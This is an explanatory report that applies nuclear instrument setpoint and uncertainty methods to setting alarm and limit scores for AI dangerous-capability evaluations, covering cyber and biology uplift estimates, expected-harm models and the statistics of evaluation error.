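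If measurement errors are symmetrical, a channel that meets 95/95 and is set exactly at the limiting trip setpoint has at most about a 2.5% chance of tripping beyond the analytical limit because of measurement error. The chance is not 5% because half of the errors outside the 95% range make the channel trip too early, which is safe. Broken equipment and faulty software add to the chance of a late trip.

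Some companies argued that since only late trips are dangerous, all of the 5% could be on that side. They would then need 1.645 standard deviations instead of 1.96, and the channel uncertainty would be about 16% smaller. The staff disagreed. They calculated that in a system with four channels that acts when any two of them trip, the change would increase the probability of acting too late by a factor of about 7.85.

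That figure is easy to reproduce. Such a system acts too late only if at least three of its four channels do. If each channel has a 2.5% chance of being late, and their errors are independent, this happens about 6 times in 100,000. At 5%, it happens about 48 times in 100,000. If a shared cause makes all four channels late together, the extra channels give much less protection, so both figures are too low.

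### The mPower pressure channel

The analytical limit in Babcock & Wilcox's example is 1,047.0 psi, measured above atmospheric pressure. The instrument measures from 100 to 1,200 psi, so 1% of its span is 11 psi. The pressure sensor is in a part of the plant where conditions should stay mild even in an accident. The company assumes that the errors are independent and that none acts in only one direction.

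| Source of error | Share of span | Error in psi | Error squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor accuracy | 0.25% | 2.75 | 7.56 |
| Sensor drift | 1.25% | 13.75 | 189.06 |
| Power supply | 0.05% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Range within which technicians may leave the setting | 0.50% | 5.50 | 30.25 |
| Calibration equipment | 0.06% | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Surroundings of the sensor | 2.50% | 27.50 | 756.25 |
| Digital protection system | 0.10% | 1.10 | 1.21 |
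| Total | | 51.84 | 985.11 |

The channel uncertainty is the square root of 985.11, or 31.4 psi. The limiting trip setpoint is 1,047.0 − 31.4 = 1,015.6 psi. Babcock & Wilcox then subtracts 55 psi, or 5% of the span, to reach a nominal trip setpoint of 960.6 psi. Pressure in normal operation goes up to 892 psi, which leaves a margin of 68.6 psi to avoid unnecessary trips.

Errors from the sensor's surroundings account for 77% of the sum of the squared errors, and drift accounts for another 19%. If the other five errors vanished, the channel uncertainty would fall only from 31.4 to 30.7 psi. A more accurate sensor would therefore help little here, but better evidence about the effects of temperature and humidity would be worthwhile. The 2.5% figure for the surroundings is deliberately high, and the company checked it against the manufacturer's data.

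The nominal setpoint is 86.4 psi below the analytical limit, and the company chose 55 psi of that, nearly two-thirds, by judgement. Babcock & Wilcox say that the 55 psi covers rounding and the assumptions behind the calculation, but they do not derive the figure. Their only firm rule is that it must be at least as large as the movement they expect to find when they test the channel, which is 15.1 psi. The method still relies heavily on judgement, but it lets a reviewer question the 55 psi separately from the 31.4 psi that came from the errors.

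### When errors run one way

Root-sum-square gives too small a margin if errors treated as random all run in the same direction. Inspectors found this problem in early 1988 at Indian Point 2, a reactor in New York State. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 89-68* (1989) reports that the accuracy and drift of several instruments had been changing in only one direction from calibration to calibration. The company had not been tracking the direction of the changes and had combined the errors by root-sum-square. The NRC warned that a setpoint calculated this way might trigger protection too late, and it wanted the company to find out why the instruments were drifting one way.

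The mPower figures show how much the treatment of an error can affect the result. Only the first row below is Babcock & Wilcox's own calculation. The other rows apply different assumptions to the same seven errors.

| Assumption | Channel uncertainty | Limiting trip setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| All the errors are random and independent | 31.4 psi | 1,015.6 psi |
| Drift and the effect of the surroundings share a cause | 41.7 psi | 1,005.3 psi |
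| Drift always runs in the dangerous direction | 42.0 psi | 1,005.0 psi |
| Every error takes its full value in the dangerous direction | 51.8 psi | 995.2 psi |

If drift runs in one direction, the channel uncertainty increases by a third even though no individual error is larger. In this example, the 55 psi of extra room would still protect the analytical limit, but a plant that had left little extra room would not have that protection.

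The notice describes other mistakes too. At Zion in Illinois, some calculations allowed for 12 months of drift in instruments that technicians tested every 18 months. At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, the company had chosen margins arbitrarily and overlooked possible errors. At Dresden 3, also in Illinois, the utility replaced mechanical instruments with electronic ones that responded more slowly and drifted more. It kept the old setpoints without checking whether they still gave enough warning.

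Engineers have also disagreed about how to extend a manufacturer's drift figure to a longer period. In an NRC example, the manufacturer specifies a sensor drift of 0.25% of span per six months, but the plant calibrates the sensor every 24 months. Adding the drift for the four six-month periods gives 1% of span, while combining the same figures by root-sum-square gives 0.5%.

How an engineer should combine drift from successive six-month periods depends on how the sensor drifts. If the drift in each period is random and independent, the movements partly cancel and root-sum-square is correct. If the sensor drifts steadily in one direction, the engineer should add the movements. Babcock & Wilcox assume that drift is random and use root-sum-square. The NRC's 2014 draft called for addition, and NRC staff pointed out in their replies that root-sum-square can give different answers for the same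 sensor. A drift of 1% a year could also be written as 0.5% per six months, but combining two six-month periods by root-sum-square gives only 0.71% for the year. The staff would still accept another method if a company could justify it.

Revision 4 describes the disagreement without prescribing either calculation. However, it quotes a footnote from the standard which says that the larger estimate of uncertainty is the cautious one for the distance between the analytical limit and the limiting setpoint.

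### Checking the setpoint in service

Before adjusting a channel, technicians test it and record the reading at which it trips, called the as-found value. They then reset the channel if necessary and record the as-left value. The difference between the as-found value and the previous test's as-left value shows how far the setpoint has moved between tests.

Engineers decide in advance how much movement in the setting to expect. In the mPower example, they combine the errors from sensor accuracy, drift, the setting, the calibration equipment and the digital system into an as-found tolerance of 15.1 psi in either direction. They leave out the largest error in the channel, the effect of the surroundings, because they do not expect the conditions that cause it during the test. The upper end of the as-found range, 975.7 psi, is the allowable value. Technicians must leave the setting within the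 as-left tolerance of 5.5 psi in either direction.

| As-found setpoint | Status of the channel | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 955.1 to 966.1 psi | Operable | Record the result |
| 945.5 to 955.1 psi, or 966.1 to 975.7 psi | Operable | Reset the channel |
| Below 945.5 psi | Inoperable | Reset the channel and investigate |
| Above 975.7 psi | Inoperable | Reset the channel and investigate |

A setpoint below 945.5 psi would make the reactor trip early, which does not threaten the analytical limit. Babcock & Wilcox still treat the channel as inoperable, because a setpoint that has moved much further than expected suggests that the equipment is faulty or the calculation is wrong. The same fault could move the setpoint the other way next time. Under the NRC's terms for a plant's setpoint control programme, a channel is also inoperable if technicians have not reset it to within the as-left tolerance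 by the end of the test.

Engineers who are unsure of an instrument's errors should overestimate them when placing a setpoint but underestimate them when judging whether the instrument has moved too far, since a generous tolerance lets a failing sensor pass. In its 2014 draft, the NRC suggested a range that contains 95% of the movements expected from healthy equipment. About one healthy channel in 20 would fall outside that range, so the NRC did not treat a single small excess as a failure. It asked engineers to look at how large the excess was and how often it happened.

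Plants also have to choose what to compare the as-found value with. Many use the nominal setpoint, which is simpler than looking up where technicians last left the channel. A channel left at 966 psi that then rises by 10 psi has moved less than the tolerance allows, but it fails this check at 976 psi. If it was left at 956 psi and rises by 19 psi, it passes at 975 psi even though it has moved too far. NRC staff informally estimated that comparing with the nominal setpoint would raise the rate of false detections by about 250% and lower the rate of true ones by less than 10%.

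### The dispute over the legal limit

US regulations require plants to have "limiting safety system settings", legal limits on the settings of important automatic protective devices. The regulations do not define "setting", and for decades companies and the NRC disagreed about which value in the setpoint calculation was the legal limit.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC from outside, reviewed an earlier revision of the regulatory guide in *Proposed Final Revision 3 to Regulatory Guide 1.105* (1999). The letter describes a dispute over which value is the legal limit. NRC staff had designated the allowable value in their model operating rules, but Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, argued that the limit could only be the trip setpoint. Technicians control where they leave a setpoint, whereas the allowable value applies to where they find it months later.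 Everyone agreed that the dispute was not a safety issue, and the industry standard of the time permitted either value or both. The staff did not rule out Westinghouse's interpretation.

The choice did affect how plants judged their instruments. According to the TSTF, a task force on the operating rules, many companies used the allowable value as the legal limit during tests and declared an instrument inoperable if its setpoint was beyond that value. This check misses a setpoint that has moved far towards the safe side, which may be a sign of a fault.

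ISA's recommended practice originally offered three methods for calculating the allowable value. The NRC showed that one of them was inherently not conservative enough, and ISA later removed all three. The NRC has never endorsed the recommended practice, although it has endorsed several editions of the standard it accompanies.

The terms were still unsettled in 2012. Babcock & Wilcox call the allowable value the legal limit in one part of their report and the limiting trip setpoint the legal limit in another. In its 2014 draft, the NRC recognised two legal limits. The limit on the as-left setting ensures that the channel will still protect the plant until the next test, and the limit on the as-found setting shows whether the channel has been behaving as the calculation assumed.

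In Revision 4, the NRC replaces the allowable value with the as-found tolerance, which applies in both directions, as the benchmark for judging whether a channel works. If a setpoint is outside this tolerance, the plant must evaluate the channel immediately, before returning it to service.

Revision 4 also describes how a plant can change its setpoints without a new licence amendment each time. The NRC must first approve a setpoint control programme, including the calculation method. The company may then revise the setpoints, but only with that method.

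### Where an AI evaluation falls short

The pressure in a pipe has a true value that doesn't depend on the instrument, and a psi means the same thing at every plant, so if two instruments on the same pipe disagree, at least one is wrong. An evaluation score, however, changes with the tasks and the harness, so a developer has to decide what counts as the correct score before it can estimate the error. One candidate is the share of tasks that a determined attacker could get the model to solve.

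The nuclear method also takes the limit as given. Engineers derive the 1,047 psi from a safety analysis, and the channel uncertainty covers error in measuring pressure but not error in the limit. Plants also use proxies for quantities such as fuel temperature, but they have physical models that connect each proxy to what they want to protect. The limit score of 70% for the invented cyber suite comes from consulting specialists. If it is ten points too high, the alarm will also be too high, however carefully the margin is calculated.

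Calibration is the hardest part to reproduce. A technician can check a pressure sensor by applying a known pressure, but no laboratory has a model whose ability to guide an attacker through a network is known independently of tests like the one being checked. A developer can detect drift by re-testing a reference model whose weights do not change, but this does not show whether the original score was correct. At Indian Point 2, the plant's own calibration records showed that the errors ran in one direction. If an AI developer's testers always underrate its models, its records may show nothing unusual until someone gets better performance from the same model.

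A plant also monitors pressure while the reactor runs and acts automatically, and its safety analysis already allows for the rise in pressure while protection takes effect. The channel uncertainty therefore does not include a growth allowance, so a developer who uses the formula has to add one.

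## Turning a limit on harm into a limit on a test score

A model reaches Google DeepMind's hard limit for cyberattacks if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A test of 120 tasks produces a percentage, which doesn't show how much harm the model could help cause. To connect the two, a developer describes a threat scenario, identifies the skills whose absence holds attackers back in it, chooses tasks that test those skills, and decides at what score the scenario becomes feasible. A mistake at any step sets the limit at the wrong score.

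### From a scenario to a set of tasks

Gekker and colleagues start with the decision that the evaluation will inform, because it rules out some scenarios. For example, a government with no nuclear plants in its territory can ignore attacks on reactors. The attacker in the scenario then determines which skills matter. In their example, a software developer attacks his own workplace. He can already program and knows the site, so a model that helps with either adds little, but he can't move through the network unnoticed. They advise testers to concentrate on skills whose absence stops most attackers, skills needed for the hardest parts of the work, and skills that let an attacker operate on a much larger scale.

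Google's cyber tests came from a similar analysis. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing. They divided the attacks into stages and used incident records and expert interviews to find the bottlenecks, the stages where attackers need the most time, money or expertise. They argue that AI is most dangerous when it sharply reduces what attackers need at a bottleneck, because those demands have limited complex attacks to well-funded groups.

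For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. One or two specialists per attack estimated what each stage had cost and how much of it AI might automate. Google DeepMind then tested four skills: researching a target, building tools, using existing tools, and staying hidden.

In the last step, which has no formula, Google uses the results to estimate how much the model would cut attackers' costs, and specialists then judge whether the model has reached the limit.

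### From a score to a chance of success

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify that last step. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create and deploy malware against a large company with a language model's help. The experts considered five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, each time assuming that the task was the hardest one the model could solve. The fastest human team had solved the easiest of the five in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours.

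In an earlier forecasting study, the group's chance of success without AI was 25%. The experts estimated that it would be 30–35% with the models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. They disagreed widely, and only seven answered every question. The researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what was being asked.

To get a limit score from these estimates, a developer must decide what chance of success is too high. Suppose it chooses 50%. If a model with a perfect test score truly has a 65% chance of success, the limit is below the maximum score, but if the true chance is 40%, even a perfect score does not reach the limit. The method therefore gives a range of possible limit scores, part of which may be above the test's maximum.

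The experts also considered only one step of an attack. They assumed that the criminals had already tricked an employee into letting them in and could use the model's full abilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to whole scenarios. Experts estimate the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success at each step and the damage, giving a range for each. A simulation then draws values from those ranges many times to produce a range for the total harm.

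### The expected-harm model

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, build on this method to propose minimum thresholds that every company could share. For each kind of attack, they calculate:

**expected harm per year = attempts × probability of success × harm per success**

The harm that AI causes is the difference between the total harm from all kinds of attack with AI and the total without it. A test score is mainly evidence about how likely an attack is to succeed. AI can also increase the number of attempts, by automating attacks or drawing in new attackers, but a capture-the-flag score does not measure that.

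Their figures for ransomware against large companies show how the calculation works. Without AI, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year, half of them succeed, and each success costs $4 million, for a total of $100 billion. If anyone could buy access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), there would be 5,000 more attempts, of which 60% would succeed. That adds $12 billion, assuming the higher success rate applies only to the extra attempts. If existing attackers' success rate also rose to 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion.

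Anterola and colleagues put the damage from ten kinds of cyberattack at $500 billion a year without AI, and the damage AI adds at $67.9 billion. They describe their inputs as illustrative. They chose the ten baseline figures to add up to an outside estimate of global cybercrime damage, which has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also leave out any help that AI gives to defenders.

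The 60% comes from a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. The result of this test has surprisingly little effect on the total:

| Complete attacks in the simulated network | Harm added by AI per year |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | $49.9 billion |
| 2 of 10 (OpenAI's GPT-5.5) | $55.9 billion |
| 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview) | $67.9 billion |

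Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year as their reference level, a figure taken from a Californian law that applies it to single incidents. The estimated harm from a model that never completes the attack is still almost 50 times that amount, because the calculation keeps the values for phishing and other low-skill attacks the same whatever the test result. No score on this test would bring the estimate for public access below the reference level, so the calculation cannot be used to set a limit score.

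The 60% is also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues get 8.4% when they multiply separate estimates for each stage of such an attack, and they leave the sevenfold difference as an open question. Using 8.4% would reduce the part of the total that depends on the test from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

The calculation is more informative about who gets access. Releasing the model's weights for anyone to download doubles the added harm to $135.8 billion, while restricting the model to vetted customers cuts it to $0.32 billion. The researchers assumed the size of these effects, which an auditor would have to measure. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release gives them.

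### The proposed cyber floor

Anterola and colleagues base their minimum threshold, or "floor", on the test itself. A model needs stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the 32-step attack is distinguishable from zero. Testers must fix the harness and the number of attempts in advance and allow 100 million tokens per attempt. The token budget matters because models' performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. The researchers chose zero because no model before 2026 had completed the attack and any other rate, such as 5%, would be harder to defend.

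The rule is meant to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result. It requires the lower end of the confidence interval, the range of true completion rates that fit the results, to be above zero. But a single success always meets this requirement with the specified type of interval, Clopper–Pearson. For one success in ten attempts, the lower end is about 0.25%. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts on average would meet the requirement in 40% of ten-attempt tests and 92% of fifty-attempt tests. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1% would solve the problem for ten attempts, because the model would then need at least two successes.

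GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both crossed this floor in April 2026. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cyber risk under its own framework and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview's result did not trigger any action under it.

The floor is a hard limit, and a developer cannot set an alarm below zero completed attacks, but it could set one on the average number of steps completed. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 steps in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in February 2026, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview averaged 22. An alarm at 14 steps would have gone off about two months before any model completed the attack. Anterola and colleagues also describe higher floors, for finding new vulnerabilities and for breaking into well-defended targets without human help, but set no scores for them.

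### Why there is no floor for biology

Anterola and colleagues could not find a defensible floor for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed a success rate for the whole process, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Researchers can use incident data to correct bad estimates in cybersecurity, but they have almost nothing to check their estimates against in biology.

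Most existing tests also cover the wrong stages of an attack. The researchers divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. Suppose an attacker's planning succeeds half the time, and all the later stages together succeed once in 1,000 tries. The overall chance of success is then one in 2,000, and even perfect planning advice would raise it only to one in 1,000. Models already do very well on questions about planning, but there are no widely accepted AI tests for obtaining materials, preparing a weapon or delivering it.

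The later stages may be easier to get through than they seem. If an attacker can try three independent methods at a stage, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%. Automated laboratories and AI design tools may also make hands-on skills less important.

Anterola and colleagues found no biology test that covers the whole process, has been independently validated and still leaves room for models to improve. The closest candidates are Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people write laboratory protocols. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so 1.97 may not differ meaningfully from 1.82 or 2.

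The researchers specify what a floor would require but do not set one. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A model would cross the floor if the 90th percentile of the simulated results was an increase above a set level, such as a doubling of the attacker's chance of success. The increase would have to come mainly from obtaining materials, preparing the weapon and delivering it. Without that condition, the perfect planning advice in the example above would be enough to cross the floor. Nobody has yet published the expert estimates this method needs.

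### A rule based on the speed of AI progress

Anterola and colleagues base their limit for AI that automates AI research on thresholds set by OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than on a calculation of harm, because such AI could increase many risks at once. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months". Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate, which Anterola and colleagues take to last a year. If "several months" means three, both thresholds amount to 12 months of extra progress: (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 and (2 − 1) × 12 = 12. The researchers propose that a model crosses the limit if it causes progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

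The measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's models had improved by 16.4 points a year. The recent rate was therefore about 2.7 times the earlier one, well short of five times.

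The two companies' thresholds match only for those periods. A company that progressed at four times the trend for a year would gain 36 extra months of progress, three times as much as either threshold implies, without crossing the proposed limit. The rule also measures acceleration that took place before the newest model was available to help with research, so a developer that wants time to prepare needs an alarm at a lower multiple.

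### What a test score can miss

A skill may be necessary for an attack without being sufficient. If the attackers in the scenario can get that skill only from the model, a low score on a test of it is reassuring. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because the attackers may fail at something else. A low score stops being reassuring if the attackers can supply the skill themselves, as when an experienced hacker needs a model's help with only one other stage of the attack.

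Tests also saturate: models solve nearly every task, and the score can no longer measure improvement. Anterola and colleagues report top scores of about 93% on Cybench and exclude it for this reason. Google commissioned a harder set of cyber challenges because it expected the first set to become too easy for its models. If a test saturates below the hard limit, no score on it can serve as the limit score.

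Even a difficult test may not show how much a model helps people in practice. By mid-2025, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether such models also helped beginners in a laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given safety training and equipment, but nobody taught them the methods. Of these people, 76 were assigned to use the internet alone and 77 to use it together with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests.

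The core sequence consisted of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with access to the models completed it (5.2%), compared with five without access (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

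Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with the models also tended to get further through the procedures. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

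Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions, which experts write in technical language, may overstate how useful a model is to a beginner who cannot recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial also shows that expert forecasts, on which limit scores usually depend, can be wrong. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of people would complete the core sequence with the internet alone and 27% with the models. Both predictions were much too high. The experts overestimated the risk in this case, but they could underestimate it for another skill or a later model.

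The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since better models, more practice and better tools could all increase the help novices get. The trial is a good reason to test what people can do with a model as well as what the model can answer, but not to raise the limit score for a model released in 2026.

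### Choosing the limit score

In the invented suite of 120 cyber tasks, the specialists cannot agree on one score that corresponds to the hard limit, but they consider 70% to 85% plausible, or 84 to 102 tasks. The developer sets the limit score at 70%, the cautious end. If the true figure is 85%, the developer will require the safeguards up to 18 tasks too early. A limit score of 85% would have been riskier, because if the true figure were 70%, a model could have gone 18 tasks past the hard limit before the developer required the safeguards.

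By choosing 70%, the developer has already allowed for its uncertainty about where the limit is. The margin below 70% has to cover only errors in the test and growth in the model's capability. If these need 10 percentage points, the alarm point is 60%. If the developer also subtracted the 15-point width of the specialists' range, the alarm point would fall to 45%. That would be the right alarm point for a limit of 55%, but none of the specialists thought the limit could be lower than 70%.

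The developer could instead start from the middle of the range, 77.5%, and include the uncertainty in the margin. It would subtract 7.5 points to reach the cautious end of the range and another 10 for test errors and growth, again arriving at 60%. Starting from 70% lets a reviewer question the threat analysis and the accuracy of the test separately. Nuclear engineers keep the same separation when they take the analytical limit from the safety analysis and subtract the channel uncertainty.

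Google DeepMind takes the other approach and applies a safety margin at a critical level to cover uncertainty in both its threat modelling and its tests. This counts the uncertainty about threats once, unless Google also set the critical level low to allow for it.

Using the cautious end of a range protects the developer only if the range is right. If a model that scored 66% guided an untrained programmer through a network intrusion in a realistic trial, the developer would have to lower the limit score to 66% or below, and lower the alarm point with it.

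## Random error in evaluation scores

A model that solves 78 of the 120 invented cyber tasks might solve 75 or 82 if the developer ran the test again, and a different set of 120 similar tasks could change the score even more. The developer has set the limit at a score of 70% and needs to know how far below 70% a model that has really reached the limit could score by chance.

Chance affects the score in three ways. The developer picks 120 tasks out of the many it could have written, and these may happen to be easier or harder for the model than the others. The model's output is partly random, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The grader, whether a person or a program, also makes mistakes.

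### Task sampling and run-to-run variation

The usual starting point is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen collection. The developer wants to know the model's average score on the whole collection. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and that average. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, it is:

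**standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)**

Here p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. With 120 tasks and a score near 50%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. It changes slowly with the score, falling to 4.4 points at 65% and 4.2 at 70%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

This formula covers task sampling and run-to-run variation together. Miller separates them:

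**variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance within a task / K) / n**

The tester averages the results of K attempts at each task. The variance between tasks reflects how much the model's chance of success differs from task to task, and the variance within a task reflects luck on a single attempt. More attempts per task reduce only the error from luck, while more tasks reduce the error from both sources.

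In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of success varies evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%. The variance between tasks is then 1/12 and the average variance within a task is 1/6. Applied to 120 tasks, these values give the following standard errors, in percentage points:

| Attempts per task | From task sampling | From run-to-run variation | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
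| 2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |

Most of the benefit of repeated attempts comes from the first few. If the model always solved some tasks and never solved the others, extra attempts would not help.

Miller advises against lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its output is, to reduce variation between runs. A lower temperature makes the model behave differently from the one people will use, and it may move the variation from runs to tasks, where repeating the runs cannot reduce it. In one of his examples, removing the randomness triples the variance between tasks.

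### A fixed set of tasks or a wider class

Whether task sampling counts as an error depends on what the limit refers to. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all questions of a similar kind, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Task sampling adds no error to benchmark accuracy, because the test includes every question in the fixed set. With ten attempts per task in the table above, the standard error is 1.2 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.9 for generalized accuracy.

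Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, says that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed set of questions but not on the wider class of questions. The ordinary standard error is valid for the wider class but too large for the fixed set.

They also recommend mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the variation between questions from the variation within them. This separation can help evaluators decide whether to add questions or repeat existing ones. On two of the reasoning tasks they examined, models averaged roughly 83%, but their answers to any one question were more consistent in the task about simple tables than in the task about logical fallacies. Extra attempts at each question would therefore reduce random error more on the fallacies test, while extra questions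 would reduce it more on the tables test. Mixed models can also give narrower intervals, but they require more assumptions about the data.

The cyber floor that Anterola and colleagues propose refers to one simulated attack, so only the variation between attempts matters for deciding whether a model has crossed it. But the hard limit in the running example concerns real network intrusions, and the 120 tasks only represent the skills involved, so the calculation must also include the error from task sampling. That error could be left out if the specialists had studied these particular tasks and concluded that any model able to solve 84 of them was dangerous.

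A developer usually draws its evaluation tasks once and reuses them for later models. If those tasks happen to be unusually hard for AI models, a model that scores too low will probably be followed by others that also score too low. Testing more models on the same tasks does not average this error away.

Developers also rarely draw tasks at random. They commission them from contractors or take them from competitions, which may favour puzzles that are quick to set up and easy to score. The standard error accounts for chance in a random draw, but not for a systematic difference between test tasks and the problems attackers face.

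### Related tasks

The standard error is also too small if tasks come in groups, such as several that use the same simulated network. A model that solves one of these tasks is more likely to solve the others, so five of them provide less information than five unrelated tasks.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with school mathematics problems made by changing the details in templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score's standard deviation across draws of problems was 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

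A standard formula from survey research predicts the increase. For groups of m tasks each, the standard error grows by a factor of:

**√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

The correlation ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in results that lies between groups. It was about 0.74 for the mathematics templates but about 0.04 for a set of programming tasks grouped by software project. Even with this low correlation, 40 programming tasks from two projects were only about as informative as 26 chosen at random.

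Suppose the 120 cyber tasks used 24 simulated networks, with five tasks on each. The formula then gives:

| Correlation within a network | Standard error | Equivalent number of unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 points | 120 |
| 0.04 | 4.9 points | 103 |
| 0.2 | 6.1 points | 67 |
| 0.74 | 9.1 points | 30 |

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which use the test results to estimate how much tasks in the same group tend to succeed or fail together, and adjust for it. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. But the method needs a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tried a similar approach, resampling whole groups, and found that its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two software projects, which provide very little information about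 how much projects differ.

Qiu's solution is to estimate the correlation from earlier results. For the programming tasks, Qiu used the results of ten randomly chosen AI systems to predict the increase in spread for 119 others. The prediction was within 3% of the median increase when the tasks came from at least two projects. An AI developer that has kept task-by-task results for older models can do the same at no extra cost.

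Grouping similar tasks also makes the result for a particular skill more reliable. Gekker and colleagues want a suite to contain enough similar tasks to show whether a model was just lucky or unlucky on one of them. But including more of them leaves less room in the suite for tasks that test other skills.

### Comparing two models

When a developer compares a new model with the last one on the same tasks, much of the task-sampling error cancels, because a hard task is usually hard for both. Miller therefore recommends comparing the models task by task.

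Suppose the previous model solved 66 of the 120 cyber tasks and the new one solved 78, a gain of 10 percentage points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of 6.3 points and a 95% interval from −2 to 22 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Suppose also that both models solved 57 of the tasks, the old model alone solved 9, and the new model alone solved 21. Using these paired results reduces the standard error to 4.5 points and narrows the interval to about 1 to 19 points. The new model is probably better, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

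Detecting small gains requires far larger tests. Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time, even with no run-to-run variation and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores. Repeated attempts also help here. In another of his examples, with 198 questions, going from one attempt to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

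Pairing makes the comparison between models more precise, but it does not show more precisely how far either model is from the limit.

### Suites of a dozen tasks

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Miller recommends this interval for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, agree that it works with thousands of questions but argue that it fails on small, specialised tests, which are increasingly common because good tasks are expensive to write.

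They simulated 80,000 sets of test results with known success rates and between 3 and 100 questions. The normal intervals were too narrow, and even with 100 questions the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also did badly. Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well. The Wilson interval contains the true rates that are compatible with the observed score, given the standard error that each rate would imply. The Bayesian interval comes from assuming that every success rate is equally likely, then updating on the results. After s successes in n tasks, it is the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s.

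Gemini 3 Pro's cyber results show how much the method matters. The intervals below treat the challenges as a random sample of their kind:

| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 13 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 23% | 0% to 23% |
| 11 of 12 | 76% to 107% | 65% to 99% | 64% to 98% |
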